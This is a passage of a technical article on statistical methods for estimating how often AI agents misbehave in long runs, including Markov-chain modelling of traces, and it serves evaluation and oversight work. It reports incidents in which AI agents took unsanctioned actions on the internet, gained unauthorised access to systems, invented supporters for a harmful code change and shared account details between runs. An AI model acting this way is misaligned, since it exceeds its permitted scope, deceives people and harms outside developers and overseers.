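The company also turned the incidents into new tests, and reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in production. This suggests that the tests measure something relevant to real use. But they only cover situations that have already gone wrong once, so we can't tell from the failure rate how often those situations arise or what other failures remain.

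OpenAI tested its new monitoring system by replaying "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The model did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in these replays, so an evaluator testing whether a change had made the model itself safer would also need replays without the change.

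OpenAI published no failure rates, numbers of runs or run lengths. It had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access, but without the number and length of the runs, readers can't tell what failure rate this rules out.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an evaluator observes 1,000 independent steps without a failure, and every step has the same failure probability *p*. As with the 300 turns without an exit, the 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a record has only a 5% chance:

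(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.3%

For *n* clean steps, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

An upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate per step still allows frequent failures in long runs. At that rate, the chance of 1,000 clean steps is 5%, so the chance of 500 is the square root of 0.05, or 22%. The evaluator therefore can't rule out a 78% chance of at least one failure in 500 steps. To rule out a chance above 5% with the same confidence, the evaluator would need about 29,000 clean steps.

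If a model never fails during a test, every step it takes follows a clean history, meaning one without failures. The test can therefore put an upper limit only on the entry probability, which is the chance of failing at a step that follows a clean history. With an entry probability of 0.3%, a 500-step run would average 1.5 bad steps if a failure didn't make the next step riskier, 14 if the model had a 10% chance of recovering at each step after a failure, and 241 if it never recovered. All three models would be equally likely to pass a test of 1,000 steps that follow clean histories.

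The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 steps are independent. If they come from 20 runs of 50 steps, and some runs are bad throughout while the rest are never bad, the evaluator has only 20 independent observations. Twenty clean runs show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of runs are bad, a much weaker limit than 0.3%.

### Short tests of a risk that grows

A limit on the failure rate estimated from short runs may not apply to longer ones. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.001% at the first step and rises by 0.001 percentage points with each step, reaching 0.5% at step 500. About 1.3% of 50-step runs would contain a failure, so a test of 20 such runs would have no failures 77% of the time.

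Even an evaluator who knew the exact 1.3% rate would forecast 12% for 500-step runs if they assumed a constant risk, whereas the true figure is 71%.

The same 1,000 steps would be far more informative as two runs of 500, because at least one run would fail 92% of the time. But two runs can cover only two tasks, so the evaluator would learn little about how the risk varies between tasks. Matching both the mix and the length of tasks in real use, as OpenAI recommends, requires many long runs. The evaluator would need 59 full-length runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs fail, if the runs are independent and typical of real use.

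### Forecasting failures before they occur

A test without failures is more informative if the evaluator knows how close each query came to producing one. Jones and colleagues use this information to forecast failures among many more queries than they test. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a failure, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful output.

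They then look at how *Q*, the largest probability among *n* queries, grows with *n*. They assume that −ln *Q* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behaviour and the worst of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The values of −ln *Q* are 6.9 and 4.6, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it twice more gives 3.07 for 10,000 queries and 2.05 for 100,000, or probabilities of 4.6% and 13%.

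Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts for the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

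These results cover separate queries, and 90,000 of those are very different from one run of 90,000 steps. An evaluator could treat each long task as a query and estimate the chance that a run of it fails, but this would require many full runs of every task. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and never forecast for a set more than a thousand times the size of the test set. They point out that attackers may adapt their queries and people may use models in new ways.

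Later methods reduce the number of samples needed for each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which the evaluator samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then weights each answer to correct for the difference. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the real model counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method can estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of including even one failure.

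*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies importance sampling to the possible continuations of a fixed prompt, and cites agents that work for long periods without supervision as one reason to do so. The correction is harder for long outputs because an answer's weight is the product of one probability ratio for each word or part of a word. Small differences between the two models therefore multiply, and a few samples can dominate the estimate.

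An evaluator may also want realistic examples of the rare behaviour, for instance to use as planted histories. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for producing probable transcripts that contain a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method did better than a simple one, which samples from the model until the behaviour occurs and then trains a copy of the model on those examples. The evaluator still has to find some natural examples first, which takes a lot of sampling when the behaviour is very rare.

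### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

When failures do occur in long runs, their arrangement may give some information about persistence. One example is AISI's security incident of July 2026, in which some agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the number of runs for the two models involved:

| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
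| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All models | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

If the 19 actions had fallen on the 122 runs at random, each run would have had a (121/122)¹⁹, or 85.5%, chance of containing none. The expected number of runs with at least one action is therefore:

122 × (1 − (121/122)¹⁹) = 17.7

The actual number was 10. If the actions were placed at random, a number that low would come up less than once in ten million attempts, so the actions were clearly clustered.

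Part of this clustering comes from differences between models, since Mythos 5 had about a third of the runs and 17 of the 19 actions. But the actions were also clustered within Mythos 5's own runs. Placed at random across its 43 runs, the 17 actions would fall in about 14 different runs on average. They fell in nine, and random placement would give nine or fewer only about once in 2,800 attempts.

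The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model with Mythos 5's 21% rate would have about a 12% chance of taking none in nine runs.

### Two explanations for the clusters

The clustering within Mythos 5's runs could arise because some runs were riskier than others, so it does not prove that one action makes the next more likely. Suppose that only 12 of the 43 runs carried any risk and that the 17 actions fell on those 12 at random. About nine runs would then contain at least one action, which matches the number observed, even though no action affected another.

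AISI's tests had differences of this kind. They used two simulated networks, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models towards unsanctioned actions, although agents also took such actions in some runs with correct instructions.

The content of the actions gives better evidence than the counts. AISI traces most of the actions to one agent's sustained activity. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the most serious case lasts 34.5 hours. The agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project, invented people to support it, and defended it after someone objected. It could not have defended the change without first proposing it, so earlier actions in this run led to later ones.

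To estimate a transition probability from this, an evaluator would also need to know how often agents took one unsanctioned action and then stopped. The estimate would depend on what counts as a separate action, since the proposal, the invented supporters and the defence could count as three actions or one.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently made their attack tools reachable from the public internet.

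Some runs, however, were not independent. One agent publicly left instructions and account details for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. An action in one run could therefore make similar actions more likely in another, so the share of runs with such an action would be a poor estimate of how likely a single isolated agent is to take one.

METR (2026) investigated another example, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI agents found an unsanctioned message board and then joined the attack. A thousand clean runs amount to far fewer than a thousand independent observations if one agent's discovery could have changed the behaviour of all the others.

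### Restarting a run during an incident

Researchers can test whether an agent's earlier actions make later ones more likely by restarting it partway through an incident and changing what it has just read. Anthropic (2026) did this after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. The incidents comprised seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic had no warning of misalignment this severe from its pre-release audits, which had never included a security exercise that both gave mixed signs of whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

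Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, but this rate is a poor estimate of the risk in situations like the one that led to the incidents. When Anthropic built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

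Those percentages may be too high for ordinary exercises of this type, because an automated auditor was trying to elicit misconduct. The models took severely harmful actions only when they had described at least part of the situation as fake, and the situation was in fact a simulation. Anthropic does not know how often the necessary conditions arise in deployment, so the 82% can't be converted into an overall rate.

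For the restarts, Anthropic took Mythos 5 back to points near its harmful actions and inserted a message reminding it which systems were in scope. The effect depended heavily on where the reminder appeared:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Share of restarts in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic attributes the decline to a "momentum effect", in which the model's own continued activity overrides the instruction, which would be state dependence. But the model might also pay less attention to a reminder from three turns back simply because it is older, even if those turns were harmless work. Restarts with harmless turns after the reminder would separate the two explanations.

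Restarts can also show whether a model's behaviour in a recorded run was typical. In one of the incidents, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the same model from that point many times, it backed away in only about 5.5% of cases. The original transcript alone would wrongly suggest that the model usually stops once it identifies a target as real.

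## Fitting and testing a Markov model on agent traces

Logs of ordinary agent runs can also provide transition probabilities, if someone labels every step and counts which labels follow which. Without such counts, evidence for persistence is indirect. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks. Success fell faster with task length than independent failures would imply, so they concluded that agents tend to persist in their errors. Mistral Nemo, for example, passed 53.5% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes. Squaring that predicts 28.6% for the next group of tasks, which take up to half an hour, but the model passed only 12.1%. As with METR's tasks, though, the longer ones may have been harder per minute.

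*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a procedure called TraceToChain. It turns a set of traces (trajectories) into a Markov chain, which is a list of states with the transition probabilities between them. It then tests whether the chain fits.

### Labelling and counting

TraceToChain describes each step by features such as the tool used, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A clustering algorithm groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry". Every completed run ends in one of two absorbing states, success or failure.

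Other researchers label steps by the action alone. *SWE-agent* (2024) calculated the probability of a coding agent's next action given its previous one to four actions. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) used the latest action as the state and needed only 7 to 43 states for each of twelve public data sets. Comparing different agents takes more work, because their logs use different formats. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) needed 45 parsers to translate 184 action patterns into common labels.

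Action labels usually don't mark misbehaviour, since repairing a program and tampering with its tests can both appear as "edit". An evaluator interested in misconduct therefore needs a grader to label each step as well. Suppose a grader labels 1,000 runs of 20 steps each. Every run has 19 transitions, so there are 19,000 in total:

| | Next step good | Next step bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now good | 18,544 | 76 | 18,620 |
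| Now bad | 76 | 304 | 380 |

The estimated persistence of the bad state is 304/380, or 80%, and the estimated entry probability is 76/18,620, or 0.41%. *Statistical Inference for Discrete Stochastic Processes* (Shalizi, 2009) shows that these fractions are the maximum likelihood estimates.

TraceToChain then smooths the estimates by adding one to every count, so that a transition nobody has observed does not get a probability of zero. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state *i* to state *j*, *c*ᵢ the number of moves out of *i* (including moves back to itself), and *m* the number of states other than success and failure, the estimate is:

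(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1)/(*c*ᵢ + *m* + 2)

Smoothing hardly matters when a state has hundreds of visits, but it can change the conclusion when there are few. Suppose *m* is 2 and an agent made 20 moves from the bad state, all of them back to the bad state. The smoothed persistence is 21/24, or 87.5%, which implies an average stay of eight steps even though the agent never left in those 20 moves. Any claim about whether a state is absorbing should therefore include the raw counts.

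Cho and colleagues smooth in the same way after dropping any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only transition out of its state. This keeps their map of an agent's behaviour simple, but it could delete a serious incident that happened only once.

### Testing for independence

The first hypothesis to test is that the next state does not depend on the present one. Anderson and Goodman (1957) developed a likelihood-ratio test for this in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, using repeated observations of a chain. It compares the observed transition counts with those expected if the steps were independent.

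In the example, 2% of next steps are bad. Under independence, 2% of the 380 transitions from the bad state, or 7.6, would lead to another bad step, and 372.4 of the 18,620 from the good state would enter it. The test statistic is twice the sum, over the four cells, of the observed count times the natural logarithm of observed over expected:

2 × (304 ln(304/7.6) + 76 ln(76/372.4) + 76 ln(76/372.4) + 18,544 ln(18,544/18,247.6)) ≈ 2,357

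If the steps were independent, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so the evaluator can reject independence with great confidence. The 3.84 threshold is an approximation for large samples. For small samples, Shalizi recommends simulating many data sets from the simpler model and counting how often they produce a statistic at least as large as the one from the real data.

### Comparing one step of memory with two

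Rejecting independence does not establish the Markov assumption, because the chance that the next step is bad might depend on the previous step as well as the current one. *Inference for Discrete Time Markov Chains* gives an example with a sequence of about 100,000 Ns and Rs. After an N, the next letter is R about 20% of the time if the letter before the N was also an N, but 40% of the time if it was an R. A one-step chain would assign R the same probability in both cases.

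TraceToChain compares the two models using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each parameter. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the one-step and two-step models, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ their numbers of parameters, the difference is:

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

TraceToChain keeps the one-step model if this is positive. With little data, it may do so even if memory is strong. Suppose a bad step follows 7 of 10 bad steps that came after a good one, and 9 of 10 that came after another bad one. Using separate rates of 70% and 90% instead of a shared 80% improves the first term by only 1.3. With two states, the two-step model has four parameters and the one-step model has two, so the penalty is 4 and TraceToChain keeps the one-step model. With 70 of 100 and 90 of 100, the improvement is 13, which is enough to select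 the two-step model. The penalty also grows quickly with the number of states. For five states, Shalizi's formulas give 20 parameters with one step of memory and 100 with two, so the improvement must exceed 160 to select the two-step model.

A rejection can also mislead, because merging two states can make an agent appear to have memory that it lacks. Suppose a grader uses "bad" for both careless and deliberate edits to the tests. Careless spells continue to the next step 50% of the time, and deliberate ones 95% of the time. If the two kinds of spell start equally often, another bad step follows the first one in a spell 72.5% of the time and later ones 93% of the time, because long spells are mostly deliberate. The merged label therefore violates the Markov assumption even though each kind satisfies it. Splitting the label would solve the problem if the grader can tell the two kinds apart,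 although each new state would have fewer visits.

TraceToChain also pools transitions from all step numbers, which assumes that the probabilities stay the same throughout a run. Anderson and Goodman also provide a test for this assumption. In the example, an evaluator could apply it by making separate tables for early and late steps.

### Checking completion times and attaching intervals

As a second check, TraceToChain uses the fitted chain to predict how many steps successful runs take, and compares the predicted distribution with the observed one using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The test measures the largest gap, at any step, between the predicted and observed shares of successful runs that have finished by that step.

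This test is also weak when there is little data. At the usual 5% level, a prediction fails only if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√*n*, where *n* is the number of successful runs. A prediction could be wrong by 27 percentage points and still pass with 25 successes, while the limit with 200 is just under 10 points.

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both checks. In simulations described in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the KS test alone rejected none of 15 data sets that had two-step memory, while the AIC comparison rejected all 15. A chain can therefore match the completion times even if it misrepresents the steps that lead to them.

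The procedure then calculates an interval for each probability in two ways. One uses the Bayesian approach that Kher and colleagues applied to separate prompts, extended to several possible next states. The other resamples whole traces and re-estimates the probabilities. One fitted framework had a 3.4% chance of going straight from "retry" to success, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%, which corresponds to one success in about 51 visits. Intervals for the transition probabilities between states were typically about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest was 34 points.

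### The fundamental matrix

Once a chain has passed these checks, an evaluator can use it to predict how a run will end. Consider a coding agent with these probabilities per step:

| | To on task | To misbehaving | To success | To failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From on task | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0 |
| From misbehaving | 20% | 70% | 0 | 10% |

Let *Q* be the four numbers in the first two columns, which describe moves between states that are not absorbing. Let *I* be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *fundamental matrix* is:

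*N* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹

The matrix *N* equals *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + …, whose successive terms give the chance of being in each state after 0, 1, 2, … steps. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of *N* is therefore the expected number of steps a run spends in state *j* before it ends, if it starts in state *i*.

Here *I* − *Q* has rows (0.12, −0.02) and (−0.20, 0.30), and its determinant is 0.12 × 0.30 − 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.032. Inverting it gives:

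| Expected number of steps | On task | Misbehaving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting on task | 9.375 | 0.625 |
| Starting in misbehaviour | 6.25 | 3.75 |

A run that starts on task spends an average of 9.375 steps on task, each with a 10% chance of success, so it eventually succeeds with probability 93.75%. It spends an average of 0.625 steps misbehaving, each with a 10% chance of failure, so it eventually fails with probability 6.25%.

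The matrix also shows which improvement would help most. Halving the entry probability to 1% would cut the failure rate from 6.25% to 3.2%. Doubling the chance of returning to the task, from 20% to 40%, would cut it to 3.8%. Both figures assume that the change does not affect the agent's other behaviour, so *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats such calculations as a way to choose which changes to test in new runs.

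### Repeated runs and longer runs

The chance of success within *d* steps is the sum of the chances of finishing at each step up to *d*. For this agent, it is 54% within 8 steps, 62% within 10 and 83% within 20. In two common measures of agent reliability, pass@*k* and pass^*k*, *k* counts separate attempts at a task rather than steps. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them do.

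*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^*k* for agents that handle simulated customer requests, where a company needs consistent results. It estimates pass^*k* from repeated attempts at a task, as the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With eight successes in ten attempts, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 62%. 44 of the pairs contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 98%.

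For the coding agent in the example, pass^8 on a single task is 0.9375⁸, or 60%. The agent's chance of success within eight steps is 54%, and the two figures are close only by coincidence.

Raising an average success rate to the power *k* is wrong if tasks differ in difficulty, as METR's do. GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on one attempt. Its pass^8 was about 25%, whereas 0.61⁸ is 1.9%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that such hidden differences always raise pass^*k* above the simple power and lower pass@*k*. The size of the gap therefore indicates how much tasks or conditions differ. Measuring the gap requires several attempts at each task, but according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), researchers often report only pass@1 from a single run.

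*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also equates the chance of success within *d* steps with the "reliability decay curve" of Khanal and colleagues. Their curve, like METR's, compares different tasks, plotting pass^*k* against how long the tasks take people. Average single-attempt success fell from 76% on their shortest tasks to 52% on their longest, but the chance of finishing one task within *d* steps can't fall as *d* increases. A chain fitted to short tasks doesn't predict success on long ones unless the transition probabilities are the same for both.

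### How well TraceToChain has been validated

The main validation used seven sets of traces imitating the agent frameworks in MAST, a classification of how multi-agent systems fail. Each set had 400 runs. TraceToChain fitted a chain to 200 of them and predicted the rest. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step was always within 5.3 percentage points of the observed share, and all seven fits passed the KS test. An observed share among 200 runs has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so chance could account for errors of this size.

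However, the traces were simulated from Markov chains with some noise added, so the assumption under test was true by construction. The result shows that the procedure can recover a Markov chain when one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. The researchers have not yet run the test on raw traces from τ-bench or SWE-bench, a set of real software issues for agents to fix, because they first need consistent features for describing each step.

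Cho and colleagues used real traces, including runs of SWE-agent and a successor to τ-bench. Knowing the previous action reduced the entropy of the next by 51–68%. This is strong evidence that successive actions are not independent, but it does not test whether earlier actions also help predict the next one. A chain built from four language models' runs on the τ-bench successor contained every transition that any of the four made. Cho and colleagues suggest that the sequence of actions in these tasks depends more on the surrounding software than on the model.

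### Three processes with the same table

TraceToChain's tests of fit did not include runs that differed in risk from the start. Such differences can produce exactly the transition counts in the 19,000-transition example. Three very different processes would give that table, on average:

- **Markov chain:** every run has the same 0.41% chance of entering the bad state and 80% chance of staying in it.
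- **Risky runs:** in 25 of the 1,000 runs, each step independently has an 80% chance of being bad. The other 975 are never bad.
- **Stuck runs:** 16 runs are bad at every step, 76 have one isolated bad step in the middle, and 908 are never bad.

In the risky runs, 380 of the 475 transitions start from a bad step, and 80% of those lead to another bad step, so the estimated persistence is 80%. The test statistic is 2,357, even though one bad step has no effect on the next. The stuck runs also have an estimated persistence of 80%, although no single run has that persistence. It is 100% in 16 runs and zero in 76.

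Longer sequences and shuffled runs can separate them:

| | Markov chain | Risky runs | Stuck runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad step after good, then bad | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Chance of a bad step after bad, then good | 0.4% | 80% | 0 |
| Bad steps followed by another, in the original order | 304 | 304 | 304 |
| The same count after shuffling steps within runs | 123 | 304 | 304 |

With this much data, a test comparing one-step with two-step memory would reject the Markov chain for both the risky and the stuck runs. But the rejection alone would not show whether the agent remembers more than one step or the runs differ from one another.

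### Shuffling, resampling and restarting

Shuffling tests whether the order of steps within a run matters. The evaluator randomly reorders each run's 20 labels, counts how many bad steps are directly followed by another, and repeats this many times. Each run keeps its number of bad steps, so a constant difference in risk between runs affects the count equally before and after shuffling. In the Markov chain, shuffling cuts the count from 304 to about 123, because bad steps were adjacent more often than the number per run would explain. In the risky runs, shuffling doesn't change the count on average.

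A clear drop does not prove that one bad step causes the next. If every run contains a difficult stretch, bad steps will cluster there even if none affects another. A run that is bad throughout also looks the same in any order, so shuffling cannot show whether its first bad step led to the others or the run had a faulty prompt from the start.

Resampling whole runs gives a more realistic margin of error. The evaluator draws 1,000 runs at random with replacement from the original 1,000, recalculates persistence, and repeats this thousands of times. If the 380 transitions from the bad state were independent, the standard error of the 80% estimate would be 2.1 percentage points. For the stuck runs, resampling gives about 4.4 points, because most of the evidence for persistence comes from only 16 runs.

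The two methods of calculating intervals in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* typically agreed to within about one point. This is expected in controlled data, where all runs of a framework follow the same chain, but the methods could differ much more on real runs. An evaluator with only one very long run cannot make this comparison. *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains* (Billingsley, 1961) surveys methods for a single unbroken sequence, but one sequence gives no information about how runs vary.

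Restarting from saved states is the strongest of the three checks because it can compare different outcomes from the same starting point. A saved state has to include the agent's files and the condition of its tools as well as the text, since an earlier bad step may have changed any of these. Restarting many times after bad steps in different runs shows whether the chance of another bad step varies between those points. In the Markov chain, the next step would be bad about 80% of the time from each point, whereas for the stuck runs it would be bad almost always from some points and almost never from others.

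To test whether a bad step itself raises the risk of another, the evaluator can restart many copies of the agent from just before it. The copies all share the same history, and chance determines which ones repeat the bad step. Suppose 100 of 1,000 copies repeat it. If the next step is bad in 80 of those 100 and in 45 of the other 900, the bad step raised the risk from 5% to 80%. Because the agent produced every step itself, this method avoids the problem of models recognising planted histories. It may take many restarts, though, if the agent rarely repeats the bad step.

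### Unfinished runs

Runs often stop before the agent succeeds or fails, for example when they reach a step limit. TraceToChain counts the transitions it observed before the cut-off and leaves the outcome blank. The alternatives can be badly wrong. Suppose an agent enters the bad state 100 times, has a 10% chance of leaving at each step, and the evaluator can observe at most five transitions from the start of each spell. About 41 of the spells will end in that time:

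| Treatment of the 59 unfinished spells | Estimated exit probability |
|---|---|
| Count the observed transitions, with no exit | 10% |
| Count the cut-off as an exit | 24% |
| Leave the spells out | 36% |

Leaving out unfinished spells would make the average spell look less than three steps long when it is really ten, because long spells are the most likely to be unfinished.

Counting the observed transitions works if the exit probability is constant and the cut-off is unrelated to what the agent would have done next. But a cut-off can depend on the agent's behaviour. For example, Khanal and colleagues' software stopped a run if the agent made the same tool call with the same inputs at least three times in six steps. This saves money, but we can't tell from the logs whether an agent would have escaped from a longer loop.

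They also found that some models used up a daily quota after finishing the short tasks and before reaching the long ones. Because the tasks ran in a fixed order, the unfinished runs were a biased sample, which inflated the models' apparent success rates by up to 15%.

### Grader errors

As with changed answers, labelling mistakes distort transitions more than the overall rate. Suppose the runs really follow the Markov chain in the example, but the grader labels 1% of good steps as bad and misses 10% of bad ones:

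| | True value | Value from the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of bad steps | 2% | 2.8% |
| Entry probability | 0.41% | 1.5% |
| Persistence | 80% | 47% |
| Average length of a bad spell | 5 steps | 1.9 steps |

A false alarm during a run of good behaviour records a start and an end of misbehaviour that never happened, and a missed step can split one long spell of misbehaviour into two short ones. An agent that persists in misbehaviour can therefore look like one that lapses often and recovers quickly.

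Such errors also make the agent appear to have memory. After a step labelled good, the next step is labelled bad 8.3% of the time if the step before the good one was labelled bad, and 1.4% of the time if it was labelled good. This is because a "good" step that follows a bad label is more likely to be a bad step that the grader missed. An order test could therefore reject the Markov assumption even though the agent satisfies it.

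Shalizi describes hidden Markov models, which treat the labels as noisy signs of an underlying state. An evaluator who has measured the grader's error rates on steps labelled by people can use such a model to estimate the true transitions. Checking every apparent entry and exit by hand also helps, and takes far less time than rereading whole runs. In this example, a reviewer would check about 560 of the 19,000 transitions, but would still miss any spell in which the grader had labelled every step good.

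### How many visits a rare state needs

The precision of a persistence estimate depends on how often the agent visits the state. For a persistence of about 80%, and treating visits as independent, the numbers are:

| 95% margin of error | Visits to the state | Steps needed if 2% are bad | Steps needed if 0.01% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 3,100 | 620,000 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 12,300 | 2.5 million |
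| ±2 points | 1,537 | 77,000 | 15 million |

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a state in its Markov chain only if agents visited it at least 20 times, and repeats the estimates in each of ten simulated worlds to measure how much they vary. This threshold excludes the least reliable estimates, but with only 20 visits, a persistence of 80% would still have a margin of error of about 18 points.

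If the state is very persistent, the number of exits matters more than the number of visits. Estimating the average stay to within about 20% takes roughly 100 exits. If the agent leaves the state at only 1% of steps, 100 exits require about 10,000 visits. Visits within the same run may also share a common cause, so the numbers in the table are minimums.

Observing every kind of transition even once can take many runs. Cho and colleagues give a formula for how many independent traces are enough. If there are *r* kinds of transition and each appears in at least a share *p* of traces, then (1/*p*) ln(*r*/0.05) traces will include all of them with 95% probability. For SWE-agent, with 51 kinds and a *p* of about 1%, this is 693 traces. If the rarest transition appeared in only one trace in 10,000, it would be about 69,000.
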